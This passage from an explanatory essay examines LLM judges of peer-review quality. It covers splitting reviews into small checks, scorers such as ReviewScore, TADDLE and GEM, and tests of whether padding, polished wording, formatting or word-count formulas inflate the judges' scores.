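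Comparing a model with people only on items where people disagree is also misleading. Researchers chose those items for their low human agreement, so a judge whose ratings played no part in the choice will tend to look better. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on some disputed items, the human seemed to beat the other humans by about as much as the model had.

Comparing a judge with individuals can also make it look better. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an LLM judge that compared AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time, so it would be unfair to criticise the judge for not reaching 90%. However, the test used just ten pairs of reports, and the 95% interval for the judge ran from 54% to 80%, so it may have been no better than an expert.

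*RottenReviews* doesn't report how well the students agreed with each other, so GPT-4o's agreement with them can't be compared directly with theirs. The nearest available figure is from NeurIPS, where the disagreement rate between evaluators corresponds to a tau of about 0.4 among untied pairs, close to GPT-4o's 0.38. This comparison is rough, because the NeurIPS evaluators compared reviews of the same paper, while GPT-4o's figure also covers reviews of different papers. But it suggests that GPT-4o may have agreed with the students about as well as another person would have.

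Newer models didn't always do better than older ones when He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the same software tasks, with the original instructions. On the notes that explained program changes, the three had agreement scores between 0.60 and 0.64, below GPT-4's 0.75. Across nine comparisons, none of the three beat the best older judge more than four times. The older judges had an advantage, because the original researchers had picked them and their prompts for working well on these tasks. Agreement scores also don't measure who was right, and the newer models may have been right in some cases where they disagreed with the human raters.

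## Does it help to break a review into smaller checks?

If an LLM judge gives a review 4 out of 7, an editor can't tell from the grade alone whether the reviewer misread the paper or just wrote too little. The alternative is to split the review into separate points, ask a narrow question about each, and combine the answers. Answering each question should be easier than grading the whole review, and anyone can inspect the answers.

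### One review in pieces

Imagine a paper about a program that predicts harvests from satellite photographs. A reviewer writes:

"The topic is important. The experiments are weak. Table 2 leaves out the obvious comparison, a forecast that repeats last year's harvest, so please add it. The authors never test the program abroad, so nothing supports their claim that it works worldwide."

This review splits into one strength and three criticisms. For each criticism, a judge can ask whether the authors could act on it, how precisely it identifies the problem, and whether it is true. Suppose the paper does report tests in two foreign countries, in Section 5.

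| Criticism | Can the authors act on it? (1 to 5) | Is it specific? (1 to 5) | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experiments are weak | 2 | 2 | Too vague to check |
| Table 2 lacks a comparison | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| There are no tests abroad | 4 | 5 | No, see Section 5 |
| Combined | 3.7 | 4.0 | 1 out of 2 |

An editor can see from the table what is wrong with the review, and can check it against Section 5. The averages in the bottom row are less useful. The false criticism raised both of them, and without it they would be 3.5. Deleting the vague remark would raise them to 4.5 and 5, although the authors would lose little. So the result depends a lot on which questions the judge asks and how the answers are combined.

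### Scoring single comments

Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, trained a model to answer questions like the first two. They took comments from the "weaknesses" sections of reviews at machine-learning and computational linguistics conferences. Three people rated each of 1,430 comments from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- *Actionability:* how easily the authors could turn the comment into a change.
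- *Grounding and specificity:* how clearly the comment identifies a part of the paper and what is wrong with it.
- *Verifiability:* how well the reviewer supports any opinion in the comment.
- *Helpfulness:* the comment's overall value to the authors.

There were too few of these ratings to train a model, so the researchers had GPT-4o label another 10,000 comments, using human-labelled examples as a guide. They then trained a small Llama model on GPT-4o's labels. A conference could run this model on its own computers, which matters because some venues, such as ACL Rolling Review, forbid sending unpublished papers to services that might not keep them private.

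| Weighted kappa | Between people | Llama and people | GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Grounding and specificity | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Verifiability | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Helpfulness | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The Llama model matched the human labels on grounding at least as well as people matched each other. It did worse on actionability and much worse on verifiability. The GPT-4o figures are for a prompt with instructions but no examples, which may be why the Llama model trained on GPT-4o's output did better.

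The narrow questions weren't clearly easier for people than the broad one. People agreed more about actionability than about helpfulness, but slightly less about the other two aspects. The NeurIPS 2022 evaluators similarly disagreed about as often on each criterion as on the overall score.

None of the four aspects covers whether a comment is true. The harvest reviewer's false criticism names a specific claim and implies an obvious remedy, so it would probably score well.

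### Are reviews getting worse?

Kuznetsov and colleagues used this scorer to test the common complaint that reviews at AI conferences are getting worse. They took about 1,000 reviews from each of 16 review rounds: ICLR from 2018 to 2025, NeurIPS from 2021 to 2025, and three years of ACL Rolling Review.

Sadallah and colleagues split reviews wherever the reviewer used bullet points, numbers or line breaks. This worked for 94 of the 100 comments they checked, but many older reviews are continuous prose. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 rewrite every review as a list of self-contained points, keeping the reviewer's wording as far as possible. The model also sorted the points into a summary, strengths, criticisms (including questions and suggestions) and everything else. This cost about $88 in total.

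To check how well GPT-5.2 split reviews into lists of points, they matched the sentences in its lists with those in the original reviews, for 30 reviews. They found a match in the original review for 95% of the sentences in the lists, and a match in the lists for 88% of the original sentences. Two people went through the mismatches and found no invented or missing content. Most mismatches came from the way the software divided sentences, or from section headings that GPT-5.2 had dropped on purpose. GPT-5.2 also put 96% of the points in the right section.

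The researchers then took two measurements for each of three qualities, one with an LLM and one by simpler means.

| Quality | With an LLM | By simpler means |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiveness | Number of points | Length in characters |
| Actionability | Average actionability of the criticisms | Number of requests to the authors |
| Grounding | Average grounding of the criticisms | Number of references to sections, figures, lines and so on |

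They rescaled each measure to a 0–1 range and used the plain average of all six as the review's quality score. The highest-scoring review, from ICLR 2021, was ten pages long, and the paper's authors offered the reviewer co-authorship in response. The lowest-scoring review, from ICLR 2019, was the placeholder "I will add it tomorrow", which the reviewer never replaced.

Median scores showed no consistent decline at any of the three venues. At ICLR, the median was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2018, by 0.02 to 0.05. At NeurIPS, it fell slightly between 2021 and 2024, then partly recovered in 2025. Many of the differences between years were small enough to be due to chance. The lowest-scoring tenth of ICLR reviews also had a higher median in 2025 than in 2018.

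ICLR provides the best evidence because it publishes all its reviews. The public reviews from NeurIPS mostly cover accepted papers, and those from ACL Rolling Review cover only accepted papers whose authors and reviewers agreed to share them. Kuznetsov and colleagues suspect that both kinds of selection favour better reviews.

Researchers could still be right that they see more bad reviews than they used to. The number of public reviews at ICLR grew from 2,800 in 2018 to 34,900 in 2025. If one review in ten was bad in both years, the number of bad reviews rose from 280 to about 3,500.

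### How far to trust that score

Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge that reviews could also have declined in a way the six measures miss. None of them covers whether criticisms are correct. LLMs make it easy to write orderly comments full of requests and references, so reviewers who used them in 2025 could have scored well without reading papers more carefully than earlier reviewers did.

To test the score, the researchers compared it with human ratings of 100 reviews from *RottenReviews*. Its Spearman rank correlation with the students' original ratings was 0.6. In the full dataset, word count alone had a Kendall's tau of 0.51 with the students' ratings. Spearman correlations are usually higher than Kendall's tau, and a tau of 0.51 normally corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.7. The figures come from different sets of reviews, but the six measures may have predicted the students'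 ratings no better than length would have.

The researchers also had experts rate 30 of the reviews again, following the students' guidelines. The experts agreed moderately on overall quality, with an alpha of 0.46, but hardly at all on the 12 separate aspects. Kuznetsov and colleagues give the average alpha for the aspects as 0.18. However, half of the 12 figures in their table are negative, and the average is about zero rather than 0.18, which one gets by ignoring the minus signs.

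Some of the negative alphas may not reflect real disagreement, because almost every review gets the same mark for qualities such as politeness. But reviews do differ in comprehensiveness and actionability, and the alphas for those were still only 0.18 and 0.25. The experts agreed less when asked 12 narrow questions than when asked one broad question.

They then wrote their own guidelines, which worked better, and rated the same 100 reviews again. The automatic score correlated at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 with the annotators' ratings on the 30 reviews that all three rated. The correlation was 0.5 across all 100 reviews, most of which had only one annotator.

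These correlations arise partly because the annotators rated the same three qualities that the program measures: substantiveness, actionability and grounding. The definitions of the last two closely follow those of Sadallah and colleagues. The guidelines also had scales for stance, objectivity and readability, but over 90% of the marks on each were the same. The results show that the program applies this definition of quality fairly well, but they can't show that the definition is right.

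Length is one of the six measures, but the ranges Kuznetsov and colleagues published suggest that it has much less than a sixth of the influence on the overall score. The longest review had about 28,000 characters and the median one about 2,500, so after rescaling, the median review gets only 0.09 for length. Doubling its length with filler would add about 0.015 to the overall score, while raising average actionability by one point would add 0.033. Three of the other measures are counts that also tend to rise with length. Kuznetsov and colleagues added the number of points partly because padding could inflate the character count.

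The other counts have similarly extreme maximums. As a result, about four-fifths of a typical review's score comes from the two averages produced by the Llama model, even though the formula weights all six measures equally. This imbalance was unintended, and leaving out a few enormous reviews would have raised the other reviews' rescaled counts and made length matter more.

Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against using the score to detect low-quality reviews in practice. They describe the work as exploratory and note that reviewers could game any of the measures.

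### Are the criticisms true?

A fact-checker and a scorer of helpfulness need different kinds of evidence. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that someone has to judge independently what the reviewed paper supports, and that asking readers which review they prefer is not a substitute.

*ReviewScore* defines a question as "misinformed" if the reviewed paper already answers it, and a criticism as misinformed if it contains a false premise about the paper. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours judging 657 points from reviews of 40 ICLR papers. They found 26.4% of the questions and 15.2% of the criticisms misinformed.

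The students' judgements often diverged when a criticism mixed true and false premises, or rested on something the reviewer hadn't stated. The researchers therefore had an LLM take arguments apart. For the harvest reviewer's last criticism, the result might be:

1. The authors claim that the program works worldwide.
2. Only tests abroad could support that claim.
3. The paper contains no tests abroad.
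4. Therefore, nothing supports the claim.

The second premise is implicit. To find such premises, the LLM translates the argument into formal logic, and a separate program checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the LLM tries again and checks that the new version keeps the reviewer's meaning. The judge then rates each premise from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy. Here the third premise is false, so the whole criticism counts as misinformed.

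LLM judges agreed with people considerably more when they judged the premises of a criticism instead of the whole criticism. On arguments, Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa with the human labels rose from 0.12 to 0.40, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.35. This is the clearest evidence that smaller checks help. However, across all kinds of points, the eight models tested still had kappas of only 0.26 to 0.38. They did worst on claims without reasons, such as "the experiments are weak", where no model's kappa exceeded 0.18. Splitting can't help much with these claims because they have no separate premises to check.

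The models had some avoidable disadvantages. They saw the text and tables of each paper but not its figures or appendices, so they could miss an experiment reported there. Showing Claude Sonnet 4 the authors' replies raised its kappa from 0.38 to 0.42, and newer models may do better. But errors also accumulate, because a criticism counts as sound only if every premise is true, and the arguments had about four premises each. If a judge is right about each premise 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right about all four only 81% of the time.

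Rao and colleagues had GPT-5 measure truth and two other qualities when they compared reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and ICLR 2023. Each measure is a fraction:

- *Correctness:* the share of the review's factual statements about the paper that are right.
- *Completeness:* the share of the paper's claimed contributions that the review mentions.
- *Substantiation:* the share of the review's criticisms that the reviewer backs up.

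GPT-5 judged completeness without seeing the reviewer's summary of the paper, because many reviewers just rephrase the abstract there. To judge correctness, it also read the authors' replies, since authors may have added a missing experiment after the review.

Correctness averaged 0.88 at ICLR, which publishes all its reviews, and 0.81 at NeurIPS, which publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree. Completeness was 0.48 and 0.46 respectively, and substantiation was about the same at both. Publishing every review may have made ICLR's reviewers more careful. But ICLR also had a longer discussion period, as Rao and colleagues note, so its authors had more opportunity to explain what they had added, which may have led GPT-5 to accept more of the criticisms as correct.

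The researchers checked GPT-5 against two annotators on only ten reviews. Its scores correlated well with theirs for completeness (0.87 and 0.59), less well for correctness (0.38 and 0.41), and unevenly for substantiation (0.13 and 0.66). The two annotators didn't agree much with each other about correctness either (0.43). With ten reviews, a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the check provides very little evidence about how well GPT-5 scores correctness, the measure that produced the main result.

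The annotators also started from GPT-5's list of statements, so the check didn't test whether GPT-5 had split the reviews properly. A comparison with an older dataset of 110 reviews did test this for criticisms. GPT-5 found everything that the dataset's annotators had marked as criticism, but they had marked only 17% of the words that GPT-5 marked. The two sets of substantiation scores had a correlation of 0.17. Rao and colleagues examined the differences and mostly agreed with GPT-5's labels, which also counted questions and requests as criticism. They may be right, but a score that changes this much with the definition of a criticism is hard to interpret.

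Scoring substantiation also gives reviewers an incentive to drop the criticisms that are hardest to support, since doing so can raise their score. On the older dataset, a review with no criticisms got full marks.

### Fluent reviews with invented details

Careless human reviewers often write short, generic reviews, but an LLM that has misread a paper can produce a long, orderly review that confidently refers to things that aren't in the paper. *TADDLE* is a system that detects such reviews by checking for six kinds of defect: misread content, criticism without suggestions for improvement, overlooked evidence, hostility, double standards and unsupported claims.

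One LLM divides the review into pieces and sends them to four checking tools. The first compares factual claims with the paper and can search other literature. The second classifies any errors, the third looks for criticisms that don't suggest an improvement, and the fourth looks for bias and hostile language. A separate model, trained on experts' judgements, uses all the results to classify the review as deficient or not. The experts agreed fairly well with each other on whether a review was deficient, with a kappa of 0.64.

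In a test on 90 reviews, 28 of them deficient, the system classified 90% correctly. It typically caught 21 of the deficient reviews and wrongly flagged two others, but it was much worse at naming the defects. The linear regression from *RottenReviews*, which relies on features such as length and readability, flagged nearly every review and classified only 32% correctly.

The researchers also replaced the final model with an untrained version. It received the same results from the four tools, but accuracy fell from 90% to 38% because it flagged almost everything. Even with a good set of small checks, the final model had to be trained to judge how serious each problem was.

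The researchers generated all of the reviews by having LLMs play nine kinds of reviewer, six of them with a deliberate defect, such as a tendency to misread trends in figures. The experts judged the text without relying on the assigned role, but role-played faults are probably more obvious than accidental ones. Removing the tool for bias and hostility hurt the system's performance more than removing the fact-checker, but this might not hold for real AI-written reviews, which are rarely rude. The test covered only 90 reviews of ten papers, and the system's lead over the best rival method was not statistically significant.

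### Comparing a review with its neighbour

All these methods need someone to decide in advance what a good review contains. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, avoid this with a measure called GEM. If two people have read the same paper carefully, one person's review should make the other's easier to predict. GEM measures by how much:

score = log P(other review, given this review) − log P(other review)

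P is the probability that a language model assigns to the text of the other review, word by word. Suppose the other reviewer complains about the missing comparison in Table 2. If the model gives that complaint a probability of 1 in 1,000 on its own, but 1 in 10 after reading the harvest review, the complaint has become 100 times more likely, which adds log 100 to the score, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. A review with nothing in common with the other one scores around zero.

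Two reviews can also resemble each other because they share a topic or a style. To reduce this effect, another LLM first rewrites both in a uniform style. A variant of GEM also gives the model the paper's abstract in both terms of the formula, so repeating the abstract doesn't raise a review's score.

Xu and colleagues tested GEM and the variant on about 180 students' reviews of each other's project proposals. GEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the instructor's grades, and the variant's 0.48. GPT-4o did slightly better by grading the reviews directly (0.54). But when the researchers replaced human reviews from ICLR 2023 with fakes that Claude wrote from the abstract alone, the average score GPT-4o gave rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while the variant's fell by 0.57. Adding meaningless sentences to reviews did not significantly raise the scores from either version of GEM.

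GEM's weakness is that it gives reviews higher scores for agreeing with each other. A reviewer who alone notices that the main proof is wrong gets no credit for it, although the NeurIPS 2022 form reserved its top mark partly for a unique piece of information crucial to the decision. Two reviewers who make the same mistake both get credit for it. A review's score also depends on who else reviewed the paper, and Xu and colleagues average over several other reviews where they can.

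The other reviews must also contain some original human thought. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, GPT-4o would get the highest score. Even with human reviews for comparison, several large LLMs outscored the average human reviewer. The researchers suspect this was because the LLMs thoroughly repeated strengths and limitations that the papers' authors had already stated. When the researchers adjusted for those statements as well as the abstract, human reviewers scored highest.

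### Which point matters most?

GPT-5.2's results suggest that current models can split a review without losing text, but where one point ends can still be a matter of opinion. In the harvest review, "the experiments are weak" might be a separate, vague criticism, or it might introduce the two specific ones that follow. If it is read as an introduction, the table loses its first row and the averages rise to 4.5 and 5, without any change to the review.

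Splitting a review can also separate the parts of an argument. Suppose the reviewer remarks that the program was trained on harvests up to 2022, and elsewhere that it was tested on the 2020 harvest. Together, these remarks mean that the training data included the test answers, which would invalidate the paper's main result. A judge that checks each remark separately could easily find both true and specific but unimportant.

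Even when a review is split perfectly into comments, its score may not reflect how much each comment matters. *PRISM* (2026) scores each comment from 0 to 2 on actionability, specificity, justification, tone and whether it proposes a solution, then averages the scores with equal weights. A polite typo correction with a line number and a reason can get full marks, while a comment pointing out that the test data were contaminated gets less if the reviewer can't suggest a remedy. A review that corrects ten typos would therefore score higher than one that identifies a fatal flaw, a mistake that a person grading the whole review would be unlikely to make.

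The obvious solution is to weight the points by importance, but the weights are hard to choose. *ReviewScore* found the importance of premises too hard to rate, so it rated how far each premise was from being trivially true. This barely improved agreement, partly because people and models disagreed about what is trivial. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest estimating weights from human ratings or later citations. Human ratings would bring back the evaluators' preference for length, one of the problems smaller checks were meant to avoid.

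None of these studies shows that a total built from small checks measures a review's quality better than a single careful grade. The separate answers are more useful than the total. An editor can confirm in a minute that Section 5 contradicts a criticism, and can decide how much that matters for the paper. A conference could give editors the table of answers without the total in the bottom row.

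## Are language-model judges also swayed by length and style?

The NeurIPS trial showed that padding a review with useless text raises the scores people give it. Researchers have since run similar tests on LLM judges. These are easier to run because a model can score both versions of a review without remembering the first.

### Padding reviews for GPT-4o

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o score human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023, one review per paper, on a scale from 0 to 10. They gave GPT-4o the text of each paper and instructions listing the four criteria from the NeurIPS form. They then altered the reviews and had GPT-4o score them again.

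One alteration added roughly 200 words of filler. Every section of the review got a stock opening that announced its purpose, and the section on strengths and weaknesses also got a short preview of its contents. GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.105 of a standard deviation, a small but statistically significant amount. Padding raised the scores given by human evaluators at NeurIPS by about half a standard deviation, but the padded reviews they saw contained more than twice as much filler, including a copy of the abstract. GPT-4o may be less swayed by length than people are, or the effect may be smaller just because less filler was added.

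Better wording raised scores at least as much as filler did. GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.187 standard deviations when it polished the reviews without changing their content, and by 0.104 when Llama 3.1 polished them.

Two other alterations removed real content. Deleting every second sentence lowered GPT-4o's scores by 1.29 standard deviations. The researchers then had GPT-4o fill each gap with a new sentence that added no significant information. These reviews still lacked half of the original sentences but scored only 0.42 standard deviations below the originals, so the filler restored about two-thirds of the lost score. Some of that recovery may be legitimate, because the filler also repaired text that no longer made sense, and GPT-4o may have guessed some of the missing points.

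### The same review in different words

Many reviewers now use LLMs to polish their writing. If a judge rewards polish, these reviewers will get higher scores for the same thoughts. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested how common this problem is among automatic measures of review quality.

They used 674 human reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers and 4,044 rewrites by LLMs, six for each review. The rewrites were supposed to keep all the judgements, arguments and recommendations and change only the wording and presentation. GPT-5-mini scored the originals and the rewrites on 29 measures from four earlier projects, using each project's own instructions:

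- *RottenReviews* rates broad qualities such as fairness and comprehensiveness.
- ScholarPeer scores a review relative to a human review of the same paper.
- ReviewEval rates the depth of a review's analysis and counts its insights.
- REMOR looks for components such as criticism, praise and examples.

The researchers left out measures on which good writing is supposed to score higher, such as readability. The paper comes from Reviewerly, the company behind *RottenReviews*, so the researchers were partly testing their own product.

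The researchers applied two statistical tests to each measure. The first, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, is used to detect a consistent shift in scores. Suppose rewriting changes four reviews' scores by +4, +3, +2 and −1. When the changes are ranked by size, the increases have ranks 4, 3 and 2, which total 9, and the decrease has rank 1. If rewriting had no consistent effect, the two totals would usually be similar. With thousands of reviews, a lopsided result is very unlikely to be luck. Because they were testing 29 measures, the researchers required a p-value below 0.05/29, or about 0.0017.

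Failing to find a shift doesn't prove that a measure is stable, since the data may be too noisy. The second test therefore starts from the opposite assumption, that the average shift is at least 0.2 times the standard deviation of the score changes, a common threshold for a small effect. A measure passes only if the data rule out a shift that large in either direction.

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 23 of the 29 measures shifted and failed the second test. The other six did not shift significantly and passed, so Amirshahi and colleagues call them robust. The table gives examples.

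| Measure | Scale | Average change after rewriting | Limit for a negligible change | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (*RottenReviews*) | 0 to 5 | +0.383 | ±0.061 | No |
| Actionability (*RottenReviews*) | 0 to 5 | +0.291 | ±0.062 | No |
| Overall quality (*RottenReviews*) | 0 to 100 | +3.887 | ±2.487 | No |
| Overall depth (ReviewEval) | 0 to 1 | +0.058 | ±0.030 | No |
| Analytical depth (ScholarPeer) | 1 to 10 | −1.192 | ±0.156 | No |
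| Relevance (*RottenReviews*) | 0 to 5 | +0.012 | ±0.012 | No |
| Criticism (REMOR) | 0 to 1 | +0.017 | ±0.033 | Yes |
| Total insights (ReviewEval) | a count | −0.356 | ±0.915 | Yes |
| Actionability score (ReviewEval) | 0 to 1 | +0.001 | ±0.012 | Yes |

An earlier draft of *Judging a Review by its Cover* counted seven robust measures. The seventh was relevance, whose average change was 0.012 in both versions. The later version averaged the *RottenReviews* scores over all the reviews of a paper, which probably explains why the changes varied less and the limit for robustness shrank from 0.026 to 0.012. Relevance had not become less stable, and a shift of 0.012 on a five-point scale would hardly matter.

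A limit that depends on the spread of the changes can also be too loose. ReviewEval's count of total insights passed because its average barely moved, but the changes had a standard deviation of 4.6 insights. Rewording a review often raised or lowered its count by several insights, and these changes roughly cancelled out across reviews. The count could therefore be suitable for comparing large groups of reviews, but not for choosing the best reviewer on a committee.

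### Up on one measure, down on another

Rewriting raised all eight *RottenReviews* measures and most of those from ReviewEval and REMOR, but lowered all five from ScholarPeer. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the ScholarPeer judge may give higher scores to reviews that resemble the human review it uses as a reference, and that rewriting reduced this resemblance. The scores still depended on wording even with a human reference. A researcher testing whether LLM assistance improves reviews could therefore reach opposite conclusions with different measures, even if only the wording had changed.

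The increases are modest on the broadest measures. Overall quality rose by about 4% of its scale, equivalent to roughly a quarter of a point on the seven-point NeurIPS scale. When Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 judge reviews of ICLR papers, it scored its own reviews 3.2 points above the human ones. If wording had a similar effect there, it would explain less than a tenth of that gap. But GPT-5's reviews may differ from human ones in length and layout much more than these rewrites differed from the originals.

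Measures tied to identifiable content held up best. The two versions of actionability show this most clearly. The *RottenReviews* version, a general rating, rose by 0.291 on a five-point scale, while the ReviewEval version, which is based on the review's insights, barely changed. This supports breaking a review into smaller checks. But REMOR's measures of examples and suggestions failed, even though they seem about as concrete as its measure of criticism, which passed.

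Amirshahi and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemini 2.5 Flash and got the same classification for 24 of the 29 measures. They take this as evidence that the problem doesn't come from a particular judge. But three of the five measures that were classified differently are REMOR measures that were robust with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Only ReviewEval's three insight-based measures were robust with both judges, so fewer than six measures are dependable.

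### Did the rewrites really keep the content?

Three computer science graduate students checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals, with two students checking each pair. Their average ratings for faithfulness were 4.28, 4.96 and 4.28 out of 5. In 94% of their judgements, they said the two versions would give a paper's author essentially the same feedback.

Unfaithful rewrites are too rare to explain the largest shifts. If 6% of the rewrites had changed the content and the rest had no effect on scores, those 6% would need to gain more than six points each to raise average comprehensiveness by 0.383, which is impossible on a five-point scale.

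Small improvements across many rewrites are harder to rule out. If an LLM turns a hint into an explicit request, authors can act on it more easily, and a slightly higher score for actionability would be fair. Better wording seems less likely to make a review more objective or comprehensive, yet scores for both rose even more. The rewrites may also have differed in length from the originals, and the analysis doesn't separate the effects of length and style.

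The statistical tests treat the pairs as independent, although each review has six rewrites and many papers have several reviews. Amirshahi and colleagues acknowledge this and emphasise the overall pattern. The biggest shifts are far too large for the dependence between pairs to matter, but it could change the result for measures near the significance threshold.

### Measures that multiply by word count

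Some automatic measures reward length because their formulas include it. SubstanScore, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how well a reviewer supports the claims in a review:

SubstanScore = (claims with evidence ÷ all claims) × number of words

*WarrantScore* points out that evidence may not support the claim it comes with. A reviewer might write that a paper isn't novel because many groups have studied the same problem. That follows only if a much-studied problem leaves no room for new work, which is a poor assumption. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such a connecting assumption a warrant. In the new measure, one LLM writes out the warrant for each claim and its evidence, and another rates its plausibility from 1 to 4. The rating is divided by four, and a claim without evidence gets zero:

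WarrantScore = (sum of the plausibility ratings ÷ all claims) × number of words

Suppose a 300-word review makes four claims and gives evidence for two of them. One warrant is excellent and gets 1, and the other is poor and gets 0.25. SubstanScore is 2/4 × 300, or 150. WarrantScore is 1.25/4 × 300, or about 94. Adding 300 words that make no claims would double both scores.

The method also, oddly, gives a claim full marks if the LLM can't produce an acceptable warrant in three attempts. In the example, a claim whose evidence had no sensible connection to it would therefore score 1, while the claim with a poor connection scores 0.25.

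To test the effect of length, the researchers had an LLM summarize 1,000 reviews from ICLR 2019. They added each summary to the end of its review, which made the reviews about 70% longer on average.

| Measure | Original reviews | Elongated reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 337 | 572 |
| SubstanScore | 163 | 285 |
| WarrantScore | 105 | 175 |
| Share of claims with evidence | 0.45 | 0.47 |
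| Average plausibility rating | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Llama model trained on human ratings | 1.68 | 1.05 |

SubstanScore and WarrantScore rose almost in proportion to length. Each formula multiplies a ratio by word count, and only these two ratios showed no significant change at the 1% level. Their p-values were 0.03 and 0.02, so both changes would be significant at the usual 5% level. But the changes were only 0.07 of a standard deviation, well within the limit of 0.2 that Amirshahi and colleagues used, and with 1,000 reviews both ratios would have passed the test for a negligible shift.

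A stable measure is of little use if it doesn't distinguish good reviews from bad ones. An LLM had labelled half of the 1,000 reviews deficient. The other half had a higher average plausibility rating (0.28 against 0.23) but not a higher share of claims with evidence (0.44 against 0.46). The plausibility rating was the only measure that both separated the groups and stayed stable, although the LLM's labels could be wrong.

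The Llama model gave lower scores to the elongated reviews, even though it was trained on people's ratings of objectivity. Perhaps reviews with a summary added at the end were unlike any in its training data. A lower score is also an error if the elongated review is as good as the original, and it would penalise reviewers who end with a harmless recap.

Multiplying by the number of words rewards padding, but it also makes WarrantScore agree better with people. A developer who picks the measure with the best agreement would therefore keep the multiplication. Three annotators had rated how well 50 reviews supported their claims, and WarrantScore's rank correlation with their ratings was 0.82. Without the word count it was 0.69, while the word count alone achieved 0.77. Replacing the plausibility ratings with random numbers but keeping the word count typically gave 0.79, so assessing the warrants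 added very little to what length already predicted.

### Length or completeness?

Outside peer review, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five LLM judges on answers to questions about mathematics, coding, facts and other topics. Its tests distinguish a preference for long answers from a preference for complete ones.

In 50 pairs, one answer was supposed to be an expanded version of the other with no new facts, so a fair judge would call these ties. Soumik subtracted the share of pairs in which the judge chose the shorter answer from the share in which it chose the longer one, so zero means no preference. In 25 other pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was better.

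| Judge | Preference for the longer answer, simple prompt | Same, elaborate prompt | Chose the complete answer, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the simple prompt, every judge usually recognised the complete answer, but only Llama and the two Gemini models also preferred answers with filler. Claude slightly preferred shorter answers, so a judge can reward completeness without rewarding length.

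Claude's −0.12 amounts to a net six pairs out of 50, which could be luck. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so those pairs didn't really test filler. The original answers averaged only 64 words, and some elaboration may help the reader when an answer is that short. None of this involved peer reviews, and all five models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current Claude or Gemini model would treat a padded review.

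Layout had a larger effect than length. Soumik showed the judges the same content as plain prose and with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On the same scale, the preference for formatting was between 0.40 and 0.76 for four of the judges and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of these pairs, those four judges chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators, one of whom was Soumik. LLMs tend to write with headings and bullets, so a judge with this preference could favour AI-written reviews over human ones because of their layout.

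LLMs that review papers seem to have related preferences. *MMReview* (2025) reports that LLM reviewers gave longer papers higher scores, which didn't match human reviewers' judgements. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), LLM reviewers preferred papers rewritten in more confident language, often by enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Judging a review is a different task, but it would be easy to test whether an LLM judge scores "this invalidates the main result" higher than "this may weaken the main result" when the evidence is the same.

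### When the shorter review wins

Goyal and colleagues argue that length bias wasn't a concern in their evaluation of ScholarPeer. Its reviews averaged 597 words, compared with 788 for human reviews and 2,156 for those from an older system, DeepReviewer-14B. The LLM judge preferred ScholarPeer's reviews to DeepReviewer's in 90.5% of comparisons. If the judge had chosen the longer review each time, ScholarPeer would have lost nearly every comparison.

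That rules out a judge that scores on length alone, but the judge could still give some credit for length, because the two systems' reviews differ in many other ways. A judge that added one point per 1,000 words would give DeepReviewer's reviews an advantage of about 1.6 points over ScholarPeer's. ScholarPeer would still win despite this bias if its reviews were two points better on other grounds.

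For this comparison, such a bias would strengthen Goyal and colleagues' case, since ScholarPeer won in spite of it. But the bias could matter more in closer contests. ScholarPeer won only 54% of comparisons with Stanford's reviewing system and 57% of those with a Claude-based version of AgentReview, and it lost to both on analytical depth. The argument about length includes no word counts for these two systems. Length bias might have reduced ScholarPeer's wins if their reviews were longer, or increased them if their reviews were shorter.

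A bias also wouldn't have to grow steadily with length. A judge might score a 600-word review higher than a 250-word one, but leave the score unchanged, or even lower it, for another 1,500 words.

A stronger test would pad ScholarPeer's reviews, as in the NeurIPS trial, and have the same judge score both versions. Goyal and colleagues already had the reviews and the judge, and scoring a few hundred padded versions would have added little work to an evaluation of nearly 1,800 papers.

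### Changing only the recommendation

Authors at NeurIPS scored "accept" reviews of their papers 1.41 points higher than comparable "reject" reviews. An LLM judge has no paper at stake, but its scores could still depend on how favourable a review is. It might have learned from human ratings to score favourable reviews higher, or it might treat harshness as a sign of rigour. Editors perhaps did the latter in the 1998 study, where reviewers who often recommended acceptance got lower ratings. Fichtl and colleagues' comparison of accepted and rejected papers didn't test this directly.

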